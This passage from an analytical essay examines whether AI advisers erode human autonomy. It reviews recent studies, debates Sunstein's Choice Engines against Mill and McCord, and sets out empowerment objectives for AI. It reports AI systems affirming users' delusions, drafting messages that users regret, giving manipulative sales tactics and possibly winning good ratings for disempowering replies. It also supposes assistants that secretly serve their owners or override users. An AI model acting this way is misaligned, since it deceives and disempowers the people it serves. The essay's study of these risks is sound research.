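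GPT-4o's advice was probably not bad by ordinary standards. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written each reply. These raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on most measures, so a more capable model does not always give advice that people think is better. The raters judged only how good the advice looked, and nobody checked whether it helped the people who had asked for it.

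### What one session can show

The UK trial is good evidence that a short conversation can affect what people do about their health, work and relationships, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Others may have followed advice to do something they were already planning. If Ana had already decided to ask a friend about physiotherapy before GPT-4o suggested it, she could truthfully say she had followed its advice.

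The wellbeing result is also limited. Someone who updates her CV in July is unlikely to have a better job by August, so a three-week follow-up would miss most of the benefit of good career advice and the harm of bad advice. The trial compared two kinds of AI conversation, so it can't show whether either was better than talking to a friend or to nobody. It also provides little evidence about safety without extra protection, because a second model screened GPT-4o's messages and GPT-4o replaced any that looked harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

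GPT-4o had far less information about these people than Ana's assistant has about her, and it could not send an email or cancel an application. A newer assistant with years of records might give much better advice. It might also be much better at getting people to follow its advice, including when it is wrong. We can't tell from the small effect of personal data in this trial which of these changes would be larger.

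### Using an adviser for days or weeks

A trial of an app called Flourish found more benefit from longer use (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*). The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks people how they feel and suggests small activities, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. By the end, the students with the app reported more positive moods than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness had fallen faster and they felt more resilient. The app had no clear effect on negative moods, depression, anxiety or stress.

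Most of these gains only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The students with the app also knew it was supposed to help, and comparing them with students on a waiting list can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of that expectation. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Even if the gains are real, they come from small, well-tested exercises that suit most people, such as a nature walk. Recommending one of these takes much less knowledge of a person than telling her whether to leave her job.

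Researchers at Google DeepMind looked more closely at whether a chatbot's knowledge of its user matters. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

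All three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up most of these changes. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on in that session, so its instructions about how to personalise may have put people off instead.

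This seems to conflict with the UK trial, where personal data made people more likely to follow advice. But Akbulut and colleagues asked people about the advice on the day they received it, while Luettgau and colleagues asked what people had done weeks later. A person might dislike a suggestion based on her own survey answers and still act on it the following weekend because it suited her.

After the five days, people in the plain and memory groups said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The group with the survey-based chatbot did not show the same drop. If the drop lasts, people like Ana could gradually lose the advisers they would need to check an AI's judgment, such as a sister who knows how she coped with the evening courses. Five days is too short to tell whether it lasts. No group went without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering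 the same questions twice.

### Asking for a verdict

People can use an AI adviser without giving up much judgment. Ana might ask for three ways of reading her manager's email, for example, instead of asking whether her manager is being unfair. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people made the second kind of request, which asks the AI to interpret, judge, decide or write something personal for them. The study analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022.

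Among messages about personal and subjective matters, the odds that someone was asking for a verdict of this kind rose by 40 per cent a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of these messages would do so in about 58 per cent of them a year later. The calculation compares people with their own earlier behaviour, so the rise does not simply reflect new users joining. Participants underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the results.

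The 52 participants used AI regularly for personal matters, so they may not be typical. Requests for verdicts also stayed about the same as a share of their messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. Asking for a verdict is also different from obeying it. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who toss a coin sometimes learn what they wanted from how they feel about the result. Ana might ask "Should I quit?" and discover from her disappointment at the answer that she had already decided to go.

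People are warier of letting an AI act for them than of letting it advise them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, then said which they would use for new tasks. They rejected all three 12 per cent of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38 per cent of the time when it was to act on their behalf. These tasks were imaginary, and people may be less careful with a real agent that saves them an hour of paperwork.

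### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Surveys and experiments can miss rare problems. To find them, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

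A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user in one of three ways:

- Reality distortion, when the AI could lead someone to believe something false. In the severe cases, Claude told people that they were right about being stalked by a network of conspirators, or that they really were prophets.
- Value judgment distortion, when someone hands moral judgments to the AI. Some people repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted the verdict.
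- Action distortion, when someone hands over actions that depend on their values. Some people had Claude write every message in a romance, including instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it.

The severe forms were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them daily. The other two severe forms each occurred at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

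Moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations on personal subjects. They made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health and wellness, but less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Because software made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, the overall average understates the risk to people who mostly ask about relationships.

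Some users treated Claude as a superior. They called it "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asked permission for ordinary decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. The role they most commonly gave it was the milder one of expert or mentor. Some of the "Master" conversations were role-play, and the classifier used to find these conversations also picked up people who made Claude call *them* master. A separate group depended on Claude for decisions as small as whether to shower or eat first. These users were often in serious distress, which may have caused their dependence rather than resulted from it.

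The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In 0.048 per cent, people had apparently come to believe something false, and most showed no regret because they still believed it. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to Claude to say so.

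### Why people liked the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

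Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which people had acted against their values got much lower ratings than average. This is partly because the researchers used regret as a sign of harm, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs still got higher ratings than average. So low ratings can reveal mistakes that people notice, but an AI still gets good ratings when people don't notice its mistakes.

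High ratings don't prove that an AI is flattering people into dependence. A tired parent who asks Claude to write a difficult email may rate the conversation highly because the email was good. The researchers accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on the number of disempowering replies.

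Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But people may also have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or a different mix of users may have been leaving ratings.

### What the definition leaves out

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as harmful only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also do not count deference as harmful in itself.

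Suppose Ana has made her forty handovers and her assistant is honest, accurate and faithful to her values. Her beliefs are true, and the judgments she accepts and the actions it takes for her all fit her values. By this definition she is not disempowered, although she decides almost nothing. The definition covers errors and manipulation but not the loss of self-government, so fewer problems fall under it as advisers improve. Mill and Pettit would both find something wrong with Ana's life that the definition does not cover.

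If an assistant secretly had Ana's job eliminated, she would be wrong about why she was retraining. The definition would therefore count this as a loss of autonomy, which a questionnaire on felt autonomy would miss.

It is also reasonable, up to a point, for the definition to leave out deference. A patient is not harmed by trusting her surgeon, and a definition that included deference would count most ordinary reliance on experts as harmful. The exception for necessary skills might cover Mill's concern, if people need the skill of working out what to do with their lives in order to know what they value. But Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not have seen such a skill decline over ten years.

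Their ratings cover more than their definition does. A user who outsources many decisions across different areas of life gets the most severe rating for potential action distortion, whether or not the decisions suit her. Ana would get that rating even if her assistant never made a mistake. The figures for potential harm therefore partly measure how much people hand over, while the much lower figures for actual harm measure how often doing so visibly goes wrong. Neither measures whether people become worse at deciding for themselves.

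### Whether judgment weakens with disuse

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on AI and skill. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised maths in three groups. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to help without giving away the answers. The third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

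GPT Base improved students' practice grades by 48 per cent, and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, puts the GPT Base group 0.19 standard deviations behind. That would place the typical student in the group at about the 42nd percentile of those without AI, a small loss but a surprising one given the group's practice grades. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI also overestimated their learning.

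*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of an online maths platform, similarly links generative AI to students spending less time on problems and learning less from them. It used existing records rather than an experiment, so other changes in how students worked could explain part of the difference.

The students were learning new material, and those who copied answers from GPT Base never learned it, so these results don't show that people lose judgment they already have. Ana has been making decisions for more than twenty years, and if she stopped, her judgment might fade slowly or hardly at all. The results apply more directly to a sixteen-year-old who has had an assistant since childhood and has never made a hard choice alone.

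Maths also gives much better feedback than life does. A student who solves fifty equations finds out which answers were wrong and can correct the method. Ana may choose a career two or three times, wait years for each result, and never learn how the alternative would have gone. She may therefore learn less from each choice than the student learns from an equation, and so lose less by delegating it. Smaller decisions are better practice because they come often and their results arrive quickly, and she loses that practice if she delegates her diary, her budget and her awkward emails.

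The contrast between GPT Base and GPT Tutor probably carries over to other settings better than the size of the loss does. Both groups of students had AI, but their results depended on whether it did their thinking for them. An assistant could follow GPT Tutor's example by asking Ana what she would do, and why, before giving its advice. She might find this irritating when choosing insurance but worthwhile when deciding whether to retrain.

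Some recent research on adults concerns a narrower part of judgment, knowing when one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Those without AI declined 36 per cent of the time in one study and 44 per cent in another, but those who could ask an AI almost never declined. In a further experiment, access to AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence. It makes sense to answer more questions when help is available, but people also did so when the advice was wrong. Someone deciding whether to leave her job may be better off admitting that she doesn't know yet and spending a week at a clinic.

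That effect appeared while people had access to AI, so it is not evidence that anything had weakened through disuse. The 2026 studies of personal decisions don't provide that evidence either. Cheng and colleagues counted what people asked for, and Park, Varadarajan and colleagues asked about imaginary tasks. Akbulut and colleagues measured people's confidence in their ability to cope and found that personalisation made no difference to it, but they had no comparison group without a chatbot. Confidence can also be a poor guide to ability, as the maths students showed.

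A better test would follow people for several years. Researchers could give one group an assistant that gives verdicts, another group an assistant that asks for their own view first, and a third group no assistant. Everyone would then face an unfamiliar decision alone, such as choosing between two real job offers. The researchers could check whether people noticed the important facts, how well they predicted their own satisfaction a year later, and whether they could explain their choice. If the group used to verdicts did worse than the others, that would support Mill's claim that judgment needs exercise.

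## Whether Mill's argument survives a better judge

An AI that judged people's interests better than they do would directly threaten Mill's argument from knowledge, but not his argument from development. Sunstein, who used research on human error against Mill in 2013, now thinks AI could correct many of those errors and still leave people free to choose.

### Sunstein's Choice Engines

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) had already proposed replacing Mill's rule with a presumption in favour of people's choices about their own lives, which regulators would apply only when those choices were informed and reasonably free from bias. Regulators could override even an informed choice if it would make someone's life much worse, though he urged great caution.

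The usual remedies for people's mistakes treat everyone alike, and Sunstein (2024) collects evidence in *Brave New World?* that this often goes wrong. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people who need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same weakness, and people in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. A label could therefore improve the average diet by changing what healthy people eat, while making everyone else feel ashamed.

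Sunstein's solution is a "Choice Engine", which recommends one or more options based on what people tell it about themselves and what they want. He made the case for running such systems on AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it in *Brave New World?* later that year. Suppose a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 over ten years. One study he cites found that buyers weighed a dollar of future fuel costs the same as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A Choice Engine could show buyers the savings, allow for this bias, and rank cars to suit each buyer's needs, while still letting them pick any car.

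Sunstein's demonstrations are less impressive than the proposal. He told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and was pleased that its list of breeds matched his tastes. But the list would have suited most people who like large dogs, so it is weak evidence that the system can tailor its advice to one person.

*Brave New World?* ends by saying that well-regulated Choice Engines could make life less nasty, brutish, short and hard. The abstract of *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) makes a bolder claim by adding "and more free". It says that Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because of who has the relevant knowledge, and that Choice Engines can supply missing knowledge while respecting people's autonomy and dignity.

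However, Sunstein does not guarantee that every option will stay open. *Brave New World?* describes a range of Choice Engines for pensions. A moderately paternalistic one would show an "are you sure?" prompt and require extra clicks, while a highly paternalistic one might let workers choose only the plan it rated best. He calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large and common mistakes could outweigh. He strongly prefers steering people's choices to overriding them, but his theory allows both.

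Sunstein also concedes several dangers. A Choice Engine might know too little about a person's tastes, or have biases of its own. Its designers might want to exploit people's biases rather than correct them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it listed ten techniques, such as showing buyers an even more expensive car first. It added ethical warnings, which a dishonest seller could ignore. *Liberal AI* says that illiberal AI is already "in place", and Sunstein wants governments to update consumer protection law, for instance by restricting hidden fees.

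Public bodies may also find good Choice Engines hard to build. Calboli and Engelen argue that AI could tailor nudges to people's own goals, but that governments can't simply copy the successes of private companies. Success is probably harder for a government to measure, because it would have to find out whether people had got what they really wanted, while a shop can count its sales.

### What McCord thinks Sunstein leaves out

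Brendan McCord, who founded the Cosmos Institute to train technologists in philosophy, replied to *Liberal AI* in the institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He thinks the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it will work. He quotes Sunstein's remark that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic", and complains that Sunstein then uses only the argument about knowledge.

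McCord draws on Mill's argument that choosing forms a person's judgment. Someone who lets a Choice Engine pick her car may get a better one, but she hasn't weighed what matters to her. Doing this once is trivial. If she does it with every important decision for ten years, McCord expects that she will still have the right to refuse its recommendations but will have lost the judgment to use that right well.

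He is right that Sunstein's two tests, whether people are better off and whether they can still refuse, don't measure this loss. His evidence that this loss happens is weaker. He cites the maths students who did worse in exams after practising with ChatGPT, and a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who believed the tools had sped them up. These studies measured learning and speed, and neither followed adults who let an AI make their personal decisions. The programmers' tools are also well out of date now.

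Sunstein's best answer, in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic*, is that making people choose uses up limited attention they may want for something else. If a Choice Engine dealt with Ana's car and insurance, she could spend more time thinking about her career. He adds that forcing people to choose may violate Mill's own principle. That is a good reply to anyone who would ban Choice Engines to protect people's judgment, but McCord doesn't propose a ban. Nobody should take away people's right to use Choice Engines, but using them can still damage people's judgment.

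AI may also improve some mental skills while weakening others. *AI and Individuality*, by Hedoin, discusses the philosopher Carlo Cordasco, who found that AI let him test an idea in an afternoon instead of a fortnight. Cordasco explored more ideas and dropped bad ones sooner, but thinks he may have become worse at defending a complex position aloud. Hedoin fears that people who already enjoy hard thinking will get most of the benefit while others lose the habit, and McCord expects something similar. Hedoin also cautions against confidence in any prediction about this, including his own.

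McCord makes a related point about Hayek, who thought people create knowledge by trying things. Suppose an AI advised every claims handler like Ana to stay in insurance, and they all obeyed. Nobody would find out what retraining at 41 was like, and the AI's evidence about it would get older every year. Sunstein could have the system report when its evidence was thin, and some people would ignore its advice anyway. But each person who stayed would have followed sensible advice, and none of them would notice that this knowledge was being lost.

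### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Sunstein wants Choice Engines to guide people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias. McCord objects that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If a man eats sensibly all day and then has ice cream at ten at night, the ice cream could be a failure of self-control or the best part of his day. A system that treats it as a failure relies on a view about how he should live, and he may experience the system's influence as self-improvement.

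Sunstein can reply that in many cases nobody disputes the mistake. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* borrows an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim about Norma, who prefers apples to pears. Like Yudkowsky's Fred, she picks the wrong box, and someone can tell her so without having an opinion about which fruit she should like. Sunstein calls this kind of correction "means paternalism" and compares it to a satnav, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen. A worker who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical pension plans has made the same kind of mistake as Norma.

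The answer works less well when people are unsure what they want. Sunstein thinks people who neglect their own future are often making a mistake, but he acknowledges that this assumes they should care about their later selves as parts of one life. Most people would agree with that assumption, but they can still reasonably disagree about how much comfort to give up now for more money later. Ana, for example, could prefer interesting work to a large pension without having miscalculated.

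In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) also points out that some people would be content with either of two outcomes, or would come to prefer whichever one a nudge gave them. If Ana is one of them, thanking her assistant years later for steering her into staying would not show that staying was the better choice.

So McCord's objection is strong for careers and weak for pension fees. Sunstein could let Choice Engines correct clear mistakes but have them just set out the facts when a choice depends on people's values. *Brave New World?* describes a "Tell Me Everything" version that could do this, alongside a simpler one that gives people few options and little information. But it suggests that AI might choose between the two versions for people by predicting which they would want if informed and unbiased. The AI would then need a standard for unbiased choice before it could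 decide how much to tell them.

Officials who supervised these systems would have the same problem. In *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's 2025 book on liberalism, Thomas sees a tension between Sunstein's respect for Hayek and his support for nudges. A government that nudges people has to know what is good for them, and Hayek doubted that planners could know this. AI could give officials many more facts, but it could not tell them whose idea of a good life to use.

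### When deference feeds on itself

McCord also argues that deference works like a ratchet. The more a Choice Engine outperforms someone's own judgment, the more sense it makes for them to follow it. The more they follow it, the less they practice choosing, and the further behind they fall.

Anyone measuring the benefits of an AI assistant could be misled if following it weakens the user's own judgment. Suppose Ana faces decisions between two options, one of which is 10 points better for her. She picks the better one with probability 0.6, and her assistant does so with probability 0.9, so following it gains her an average of (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3 points per decision. If ten years of following it reduced her own probability to 0.5, the gain would be (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 points. The assistant's apparent benefit would have grown by a third although the assistant had not improved.

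Sunstein could correct for this by comparing the assistant's choices with those Ana would have made if she had stayed in practice. The gain would then still be 3 points, and a researcher could estimate it from similar people who had never used an assistant. He could add that it isn't foolish to defer to a better judge, and that refusing help has its own disadvantages. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complex decisions or let somebody else control how their choices are arranged.

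McCord's best point about the ratchet builds on a danger Sunstein concedes. A person who has spent years trusting a good system may be unable to tell when it, or another one, starts exploiting her. Sunstein relies on regulation to prevent this. If McCord is right, regulators would need to get more effective as people became more dependent, because fewer users would notice the problems they missed.

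### Which objections fade as AI improves

The same example can include the main objections to following a better judge. All the numbers are invented and are meant to show which ones change as the assistant improves.

- **Having chosen.** Suppose making the decision herself is worth 1 point to Ana.
- **Lost skill.** Suppose following the assistant lowers her chance of choosing well by one percentage point in each of five later decisions that she has to make alone. If 10 points are at stake each time, this costs her 5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5 points.
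- **Serving someone else.** Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant really serves its owner or an advertiser. It would then pick the better option for her only 30 per cent of the time, so the expected cost is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 0.6 points.

Following the assistant is then worth 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 points. Each of the other rows in the table changes something.

| Case | Gain from better judgment | Having chosen | Lost skill | Serving someone else | Net |
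|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Always right when it serves Ana | 4.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| Always right and always available | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| Always right and available, but having chosen is worth 5 points | 4.0 | −5.0 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Always right and available, and always picks the worse option for her if it serves someone else | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
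| The same, with a 50 per cent chance that it serves someone else | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |

If Ana's skill at making decisions matters only for its results, losing it does her no harm as long as she never has to decide without the assistant. But if exercising good judgment is part of living well, as Mill thought, she loses something however reliable the assistant is.

The value of having chosen doesn't shrink as the adviser improves, either. Ana already picks the better option six times in ten, so even a perfect adviser can gain her only 4 points per decision on average. If having chosen her career is worth more than that to her, no improvement in the adviser's judgment will make it worth giving up that choice.

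An assistant that serves someone else can do Ana more harm as it improves, because a system that understands her better can also exploit her better. In the starting case, following the assistant stops being worthwhile once the chance that it serves someone else reaches 25 per cent. If the assistant is always right, always available and able to exploit her perfectly, the limit rises only to 30 per cent. Even perfect judgment therefore hardly reduces how much Ana needs to trust the people who control the assistant.

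The model also covers only one person. If a hundred accountants each mislead one client, the others can notice and warn people, but a company that changes the aim of an assistant used by 100 million people can mislead them all on the same day.

### What control adds to advice

So far, Ana has followed the assistant voluntarily. To see what the assistant would gain by overriding her, suppose they make their mistakes independently. In 100 decisions, Ana alone gets 60 right and the assistant 90. They disagree on 42, and the assistant is right on 36 of those and Ana on 6.

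Now suppose the assistant only advises her, and she accepts its advice in 27 of the 36 cases where it is right and in 3 of the 6 where it is wrong. She then gets 60 + 27 − 3 = 84 decisions right. She accepts three-quarters of its good corrections, about the same as the share of people in the UK trial who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem.

If the assistant overrode Ana whenever she refused its advice, she would end up with 90 right decisions. Advice therefore adds 24 right decisions, and control adds only 6 more. Control can help only when Ana refuses good advice. When she accepts the advice, there is nothing to override, and when she rightly refuses bad advice, overriding her does harm.

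If the assistant were always right and she still accepted three-quarters of its corrections, advice would add 30 right decisions and control another 10. A better judge therefore strengthens the case for control as well as for advice, but advice still provides three-quarters of the benefit. An assistant with such a good record might also persuade her more often, and if she accepted 36 of its 40 corrections, control would add only 4 right decisions.

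Overriding people also harms them in ways that advising them doesn't. When the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, it has to override Ana 12 times to gain 6 right decisions, or 60 points. That is worth doing only if each override does her less than 5 points of harm on average, counting her resentment and the lost value of choosing for herself. With a perfect assistant, each override would gain the full 10 points.

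Giving the system control also removes her protection if it serves someone else. Suppose a disloyal system picks the better option 30 per cent of the time, and she still accepts three-quarters of its good corrections and half of its bad ones. She gets 48 decisions in 100 right if it can only advise her, and 30 if it can override her. Control therefore means 18 fewer right decisions if the system is disloyal and 6 more if it is loyal, so it does more harm than good once the chance of disloyalty exceeds one in four. If a loyal system always picked the better option and a disloyal one always picked the worse, control would mean 10 more right decisions or 30 fewer, and the threshold would still be one in four.

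One assumption behind these results is that Ana can really refuse, which would be false if the system could talk her into anything. A default she never looks at poses a milder form of the same problem, because she accepts it without judging it.

The other assumption is that all the decisions matter equally. If Ana refused advice to have a lump examined, and the lump was a treatable cancer, overriding that refusal could be worth more than all the advice she accepted. This is the best argument for control, but it supports a narrow power to step in when someone's life is at risk much better than it supports a general power to run people's lives.

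### What is left of Mill's argument

Mill's claim that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions would be false of an assistant that judged Ana's interests better than she does. The claim is still largely true of today's digital twins, which often predict individuals no better than an average would. Mill's claim that people have far better means of knowing their own circumstances than anyone else does would also be false of such an assistant. Ana would still be the first to know how she felt this morning, but she could share that information with the assistant.

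Mill's claim that each person has the greatest interest in their own well-being still holds. He could treat interest and knowledge as one advantage because, in his time, the same person usually had both. AI separates them, because an assistant might know more than anyone about what is good for Ana and yet have no stake in it, while the company that runs it has a stake in her subscription. Whether the assistant's knowledge leads to better decisions for her then depends on what its makers have told it to aim at. Mill's warning that the public would interfere wrongly and in the wrong place now applies to those makers.

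Mill also assumed that whoever is likely to decide best should have the final say. That premise supported Ana's claim to the final say while she was the best judge, but it would count against her once an AI judged better. People who want her to keep the final say should therefore drop that premise. They can argue instead that the decision is hers by right, or that nobody can be sure enough whom a powerful assistant will serve. In most decisions, she would lose fairly little by keeping the final say, because she could get most of the benefit of the AI's better judgment by listening to its advice.

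Mill's argument that people develop their judgment by making their own choices does not depend on who judges best, so it survives even if an AI adviser judges better. It still needs evidence that adults' judgment weakens with disuse. His case for experiments of living also survives, because an AI adviser can learn how unusual lives turn out only if some people live them.

Ana most needs a reason to trust the assistant's makers, and the assistant's good advice can't fully provide one. She can check whether it found her cheaper insurance, but not what its owners will ask it to do after next year's takeover.

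## Objectives that protect human power

If Ana can't be sure whom her assistant will serve, and its makers can't be sure what welfare is, the makers might give it the more modest aim of keeping her able to get what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. The assistant would not have to work out whether she would be happier as a physiotherapist, only whether she could become one if she tried. Researchers have been formalizing this idea mathematically for two decades, and some now propose it as the main aim of highly capable AI systems.

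### Power measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. A person's actions go in at one end, and the later state of the world comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that the actions could carry about the later state:

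empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the person's action, S is the later state and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(S) is how unsure an observer would be about the later state before seeing the action, and H(S | A) is how unsure they would be after seeing it. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person could choose each action.

Suppose Ana can apply for one of four jobs and is certain to get the one she applies for. If she is equally likely to pick any of them, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which job she will get and has none left after seeing her application, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the employers close, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a lottery gave her one of the four jobs whatever she applied for, seeing her application would not reduce the observer's uncertainty, and her empowerment would be zero.

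*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this measure as an assistant's aim with real users. It began with a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by four heavy blocks, and a robot that could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the robot tried to guess the destination from all the squares on the grid, the person reached it in only half of the trials, because the robot sometimes moved a block onto it. When the robot maximised the person's empowerment instead, the person always reached the destination. But guessing worked better when the robot had only two candidates and one was right, because the person then always arrived and took about 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8.

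Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that could change their commands but could not see the landing site. They landed 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that was also rewarded for keeping the craft controllable, a rough stand-in for empowerment. When Du and colleagues gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many landing sites within reach but meant the craft never landed. An assistant with the same fault might never pay Ana's deposit on a course, because leaving her savings untouched means she can still afford any of them.

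Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the next step became hard to predict, on the theory that the programmer has a real decision to make there. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted less of the accepted code.

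This works for code because the predictable parts are mostly routine. In the rest of life, a decision can be predictable and still matter a great deal. An assistant that left Ana only the decisions it could not predict would take over more of her life as its predictions improved, and would leave her nothing to decide if they became perfect.

### Counting goals instead of effects

Empowerment also counts effects that nobody cares about. An app with 1,000 wallpapers would give Ana log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a free choice between insurance and physiotherapy would give her 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that an assistant maximising empowerment can give a person this sort of useless influence rather than a set of options that would let them achieve every goal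 they might have. In their simulations, empowerment and two measures that account for goals agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

One of those measures comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived most of its formulas from explicit principles. For each goal a person might have, the machine estimates C, the probability that they would reach it if they tried, marked down for delay. The estimate allows for the person's habits and mistakes and for what they expect other people to do. Their power is then

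I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all their possible goals. The principles include that a goal nobody could reach adds nothing, and that power in two unrelated areas of life adds up. Another is that reliable options are worth more than uncertain ones, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Two careers that Ana could certainly enter then give her log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four careers with an even chance each give her log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0.

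Ana can certainly keep her job and has a 60 per cent chance of qualifying as a physiotherapist. Ignoring delay and her other goals, her power is log₂ (1 + 0.36) = 0.44 bits. If her assistant coached her in anatomy and raised her chance to 90 per cent, her power would rise to log₂ (1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits. If the assistant withdrew her application, her power would fall to zero. So the assistant has a reason to coach her and leave her application alone, without any opinion about which career she should choose.

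### Adding up power across people and years

A machine that affects many people needs a way to combine their power. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people. The formula gives most weight to whoever has least power, and a larger ξ increases that weight. Suppose Ana and her neighbour have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. Their combined score is −log₂ (½ + ½) = 0. If the machine took away Ana's last choice, her term in the sum would rise from ½ to 1, and the score would fall below zero however much power her neighbour gained.

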